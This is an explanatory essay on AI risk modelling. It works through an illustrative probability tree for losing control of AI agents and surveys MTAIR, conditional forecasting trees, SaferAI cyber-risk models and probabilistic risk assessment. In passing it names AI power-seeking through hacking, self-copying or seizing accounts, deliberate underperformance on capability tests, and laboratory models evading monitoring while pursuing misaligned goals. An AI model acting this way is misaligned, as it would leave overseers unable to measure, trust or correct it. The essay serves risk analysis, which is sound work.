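This avoids combining doubtful weights into a total that looks precise. But it works best for readers who control the condition, as governments together control emissions. A charity deciding whether to fund AI safety or malaria nets has little control over how fast AI improves. Unless it would make the same choice whether a scenario's weight was 30% or 70%, it will have to supply the weights itself.

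## How can an AI-risk tree be built so that its numbers are probabilities?

A charity that has to supply its own weights can choose weights that are probabilities. The small tree below shows how to calculate the chance that humans lose control of powerful AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own, if people have already built them. All the numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

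```
GIVEN THAT PEOPLE BUILD POWERFUL AI AGENTS
(all numbers illustrative)

Is alignment hard?
|-- hard 0.5
|   |-- serious failure 0.8
|   |   |-- control lost 0.6   0.5 x 0.8 x 0.6 = 0.24
|   |   `-- control kept 0.4   0.5 x 0.8 x 0.4 = 0.16
|   `-- no serious failure 0.2       0.5 x 0.2 = 0.10
`-- easy 0.5
    |-- serious failure 0.2
    |   |-- control lost 0.1   0.5 x 0.2 x 0.1 = 0.01
    |   `-- control kept 0.9   0.5 x 0.2 x 0.9 = 0.09
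    `-- no serious failure 0.8       0.5 x 0.8 = 0.40
```

The probabilities of the six paths sum to 1. Two paths end with control lost, so the risk is 0.24 + 0.01 = 25%.

Someone who estimates the stages one at a time can easily get less than the correct 25%. The overall chance of a serious failure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. The chance of losing control after a failure is 60% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy. Averaging these gives 35%, and 50% × 35% is 17.5%. This average wrongly treats hard and easy alignment as still equally likely after a serious failure. A failure is four times as likely if alignment is hard, so after one, the chance that alignment is hard is 80%. The chance of losing control is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%, and 50% × 50% is 25%.

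So far the tree counts only losses of control that follow a serious failure. People might instead hand over one decision after another without noticing any failure, or lose control in a way nobody has thought of. A residual branch covers these routes. If the chance of losing control by these routes is 5% in the 75% of futures not yet counted, the branch adds 3.75 percentage points, bringing the total to 28.75%.

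That total is still conditional on people building the agents. If there is a 60% chance that they do, the unconditional risk from these routes is about 17%.

### Events that someone could judge

The 0.8 is a probability only if somebody has defined what counts as a serious failure. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an early attempt to build a much larger model, and the project team ran into this problem. They started from a diagram of disagreements about AI risk by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and built a map of linked hypotheses in software that can take a probability at each point. The map covers possible paths to human-level machine intelligence, how quickly capabilities might grow afterwards, whether safety research could help, and several ways of losing control.

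*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that a forecast of when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is unhelpful if the forecasters mean different things by the term. The team therefore decided to sort out the vocabulary before collecting numbers from experts. Their method was to give people cards with terms on them, ask them to group the cards, and discuss why they grouped them that way, though at that point the team had tried this only among themselves. They also thought the map might turn out to be more valuable than any numbers put into it.

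The Forecasting Research Institute focused on writing questions with definite answers. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three forecasters with excellent records. Each gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria.

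One of these could replace "serious failure" in the tree. It is about whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system because it has sought power, for instance by hacking, copying itself or taking over financial accounts. Another is about whether AI systems will restrict people's lives by 2030, which would count as happening if, in some country, they froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

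Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their view of the risk. The researchers combined the two answers into a "value of information", so an alarming but nearly impossible event scores low. They compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, averaged only about 6% of the maximum possible score. Eight people is a small sample, but their answers suggest that no single early event would resolve much of their uncertainty about the risk.

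Carlsmith worried that exact definitions exclude scenarios that ought to count. A residual branch largely solves this, because the tree still includes a loss of control that narrowly misses the definition of serious failure. But changing a definition means estimating the numbers again. If a serious failure had to cause a trillion dollars of damage, its chance in the hard world would be below 80%, and the chance of losing control afterwards would probably be above 60%.

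"Alignment is hard" also needs a definition. It might mean that the best training methods available when the first such agents are deployed fail some agreed test. It can't mean "there will be a serious failure", because then the 0.8 would have to be 1.

### Showing the common cause

The tree puts the difficulty of alignment first because it affects both later stages. A Bayesian network is a diagram that can show such dependencies in larger problems. Each uncertain fact is a node, and arrows run to it from the facts its probability depends on. Here, arrows would run from difficulty to failure, and from both to loss of control. The network can also be used to calculate the probability that alignment is hard after a failure has been observed, which in this case is 80%.

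The most detailed AI-risk models of this kind deal with cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the non-profit SaferAI, estimates the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. It recommends giving a separate node to anything that affects several steps, such as the attacker's skill.

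*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For one of them, ransomware against smaller companies, nine security experts estimated how each number would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly hard test problems, then discussed and revised their answers. AI models playing five different experts supplied the estimates for all nine attacks. By these estimates, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases.

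In each run of the simulation, the team drew all the numbers from a single expert, which avoids the problem with Bates's simulation.

The team also made a riskier choice when it asked experts for the chance of each step given success in the step just before it, rather than in all the earlier steps. They argue that this makes no difference because an attack needs every step. That is true if a step can succeed only when all the earlier ones have, but otherwise the choice can change the result. In the earlier example with four stages in a hard or easy world, each stage after the first has an 82% chance given only the stage before. Multiplying those numbers gives 0.5 × 0.82³ = 27.6%, but the correct answer is 32.8%. The team made every step conditional on the AI's test score, which removes some of this error but not the part that comes from other shared causes.

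Murray and colleagues acknowledge further gaps. They don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. They also assume that tests reveal what an AI system can do. If the testers don't try hard enough, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the tests will be too low.

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Meyer reports that the program converted Carlsmith's argument in minutes, compared with weeks by hand, but describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary. Even a faithful conversion can't supply probabilities that the author never stated. Carlsmith's six numbers are enough to calculate his total, but a full joint distribution over six yes-or-no premises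 can need as many as 63. Someone still has to estimate, for example, how likely dangerous power-seeking is if alignment is not difficult.

### Exclusive forks and the residual branch

"Hard" and "easy" are exclusive and exhaustive if "easy" means "not hard". Lists of AI risks rarely divide the possibilities this neatly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Those probabilities total more than 120%, so the risks can't be the branches of one fork. The estimates can still be consistent, because several of the catastrophes could happen in the same future.

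The SaferAI team uses separate rules for exclusive and overlapping methods of attack. A data thief might send the data out through the network or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but the risk of exposure means that using one method rules out the other, so the chances of success by each method can be added. If an attacker can try several methods independently, the team allows for the overlap. A list of routes to an AI catastrophe may need both rules, and may also need to include a common cause for routes that tend to occur together.

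Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term to cover routes that the model omits, much like the residual branch. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while accepting that they hadn't listed every possible path. A zero leak term would be harder to defend in a model of losing control to AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an AI system can find ways of failing that its designers never anticipated. They compare assessing one to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

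Nobody can say that 5% is the right size for the residual branch, but leaving the branch out is equivalent to setting it at 0%. It is therefore sensible to try several values. The tree's total is about 26% with a residual of 1%, and 40% with a residual of 20%. The experiments with fault trees suggest that a first guess at the residual is likely to be too low. If the person choosing the number can name something in the branch, such as a gradual handover of decisions, they should give it its own branch and then ask again what else is missing.

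### When the tree and a direct estimate disagree

A person can check the tree by estimating the total risk directly, preferably before seeing the tree's result. Both estimates have to use the same starting condition, deadline and definition of losing control, or they may differ simply because they measure different things.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public run a similar check. Forecasters on the website estimate the probability that AI nearly wipes out humanity by 2100, the probabilities of four earlier events, and the probability of the disaster if each event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an early event 20%, and the disaster 10% if that event happens and 1% if it doesn't. These answers imply a total probability of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% for the disaster. If she also puts the total at 5%, she has to change at least one of her four answers.

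Suppose she accepts the tree above, which totals 28.75%, but her direct estimate is 10%. Averaging the two gives about 19% but doesn't show which of her beliefs was wrong. She would learn more by working out what changes to the tree would give 10%. If she changes only one number, she must lower the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to about 7%, or the chance of losing control after a failure in a hard world from 60% to about 11%. She could also make several smaller changes, such as putting hard alignment at 30%, failure in a hard world at 60% and loss of control after that failure at 20%, which would bring the total to just under 10%.

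If she finds one of these versions believable, she should revise the tree. Perhaps she realises that her 10% came from expecting governments to ban such systems after the first frightening incident, and that she forgot this when she wrote 60%. If none is believable, she should raise the direct estimate. If she still can't decide, she should report both figures, because neither method is reliable enough to overrule the other automatically.

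Jakub Krys, who worked on the cyber models, argues from experience that experts give better answers to detailed questions than to a single broad one. But according to the SaferAI methodology, a broad question lets experts draw on knowledge of outcomes without listing every way of reaching them. When they estimate narrow steps instead, each may picture a different mechanism, and the combined numbers may not describe any coherent scenario.

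Outside review can catch some bad numbers. In one test, the SaferAI team secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities a security expert was about to review, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. But the test involved only one expert, in a field where attacks happen every day. A reviewer of the 0.6 for losing control after a failure would have no such experience to compare it with.

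Another possibility is to give the tree itself a weight. The MTAIR team planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasting and the chance that their own model was wrong. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a diagram of their software demonstration, in which Carlsmith's argument is the "inside view" and is weighed against more general considerations. This at least makes explicit the kind of discount that Carlsmith mixed into his premises.

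To apply this discount, our forecaster also needs the probability she would give without the tree. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the tree is worthless, and would otherwise believe 10%, her total is 0.7 × 28.75% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 23%. The 28.75% must then be her probability given that the tree is *not* worthless, or she will have discounted it twice.

### What carries over from earthquakes and climate

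Seismologists' fixes to a tree's structure carry over well to AI risk. Seismologists replace a set of near-identical models with branches for different values of one quantity, and an AI-risk forecaster can likewise replace five overlapping theories of alignment difficulty with a scale of difficulty. Seismologists also link branches that share the same uncertainty, as the fork for alignment difficulty does here.

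An AI-risk tree can just as easily report risk separately for each scenario, as climate scientists do for each emissions pathway. With the residual branch included, the risk in the tree is about 51% if alignment is hard and 7% if it is easy. Readers who don't believe the 50–50 split can apply their own. For example, someone who gives hard alignment a 20% chance gets a total risk of about 16%.

The evidence behind the numbers is much harder to borrow. The branch widths in the European earthquake model were based on recordings from many regions. We have only one civilisation, so any spread around the 60% has to come from judgment. Applying climate scientists' penalty for similar models to AI experts would also require judgment, because the experts' numbers can match through copying or through independent agreement.

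Nobody can check the chance of a one-off catastrophe against a long record, the way seismologists check predicted earthquake rates against catalogues covering centuries. But people can check early stages and intermediate events, such as whether anyone builds powerful agents and whether serious failures follow. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions will have answers by 2030. In the tree, a serious failure would raise the risk from 28.75% to 52.5%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. A forecaster can record those figures now and later see whether their estimate changes by that much.

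Accurate forecasts of early stages are little evidence that a forecaster will be right about the last one. Two people might agree on everything except whether the chance of losing control after a failure in a hard world is 60% or 6%. Their track records will be identical until the last stage, when it may be too late to learn from the difference.

Laboratory tests can provide some evidence sooner. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. The researchers therefore put AI models in contained scenarios where they pursued misaligned objectives while trying to evade monitoring, and compared each model's failure rate with a score meant to predict it. The results help estimate the chance of a serious failure, but using them in the tree also requires judging how often a system that fails in the laboratory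 would fail outside it, and whether people would regain control.

Ranges are another partial solution. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors use bands that each span a factor of ten instead of exact probabilities, and write down the assumptions behind each judgment. But multiplying bands this wide across several stages gives a range so wide that readers learn very little from it, as with the IPCC's likelihood phrases.

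Nuclear engineers have multiplied probabilities along the branches of event trees since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why the method needs adapting for AI. The method assumes that engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is reasonable for a reactor but not for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended setting. The authors think Bayesian networks help by making dependence between events explicit, but large networks are hard to compute and need many numbers that experts struggle to estimate well. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the authors found no agreement on what that is.

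### Should anyone publish the numbers?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that any simple model can settle whether AI would cause extinction. We shouldn't test the question by experiment unless we are already confident that AI wouldn't cause extinction. A theoretical model would have to represent the features that the argument for extinction depends on, such as an AI system's ability to get round restrictions in ways its designers didn't foresee. Each such feature makes the model harder to analyse, so current scientific methods might fail to detect the danger even if it is real.

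The tree in this section falls far short of their conditions. It has a branch labeled "Control lost" but doesn't explain how an AI system would take control or why people would fail to stop it. So the tree can only show what total follows from beliefs someone already holds, and can't be evidence that AI is dangerous.

Sienicki and Sienicki, who give no figures, object to multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every route to disaster, because the routes work differently. For example, a person can do terrible harm with an AI system that has almost no autonomy. Using a separate tree for each route would meet that objection, but it wouldn't supply the calibrated numbers that Sienicki and Sienicki found missing. Even for cyberattacks, where there is far more data, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

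Carlsmith prefers numbers to vague phrases. He also doubts that people can avoid estimating the risk by refusing to state a probability, because our actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts. A government that spends nothing on preventing a loss of control is acting as if the risk were very small or impossible to reduce. Writing down a number lets others ask whether the government believes that.

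*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that people locate a disagreement by borrowing another person's breakdown of a question and filling in their own probabilities. If two people fill in the same tree and differ only on how likely alignment is to be hard, they know what to argue about. The post warns that people who disagree often break the question down differently, in which case they should compare their trees before their numbers.

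The total would still be unsuitable for some purposes, such as enforcing a legal limit on risk. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can test parts and count accidents to see whether an aircraft is likely to comply. A regulator who set a similar limit on losing control to AI would depend on numbers like the 60%, which a company could lower to 6% without contradicting any data. A limit on serious failures would be easier to enforce because an inspector could count them.
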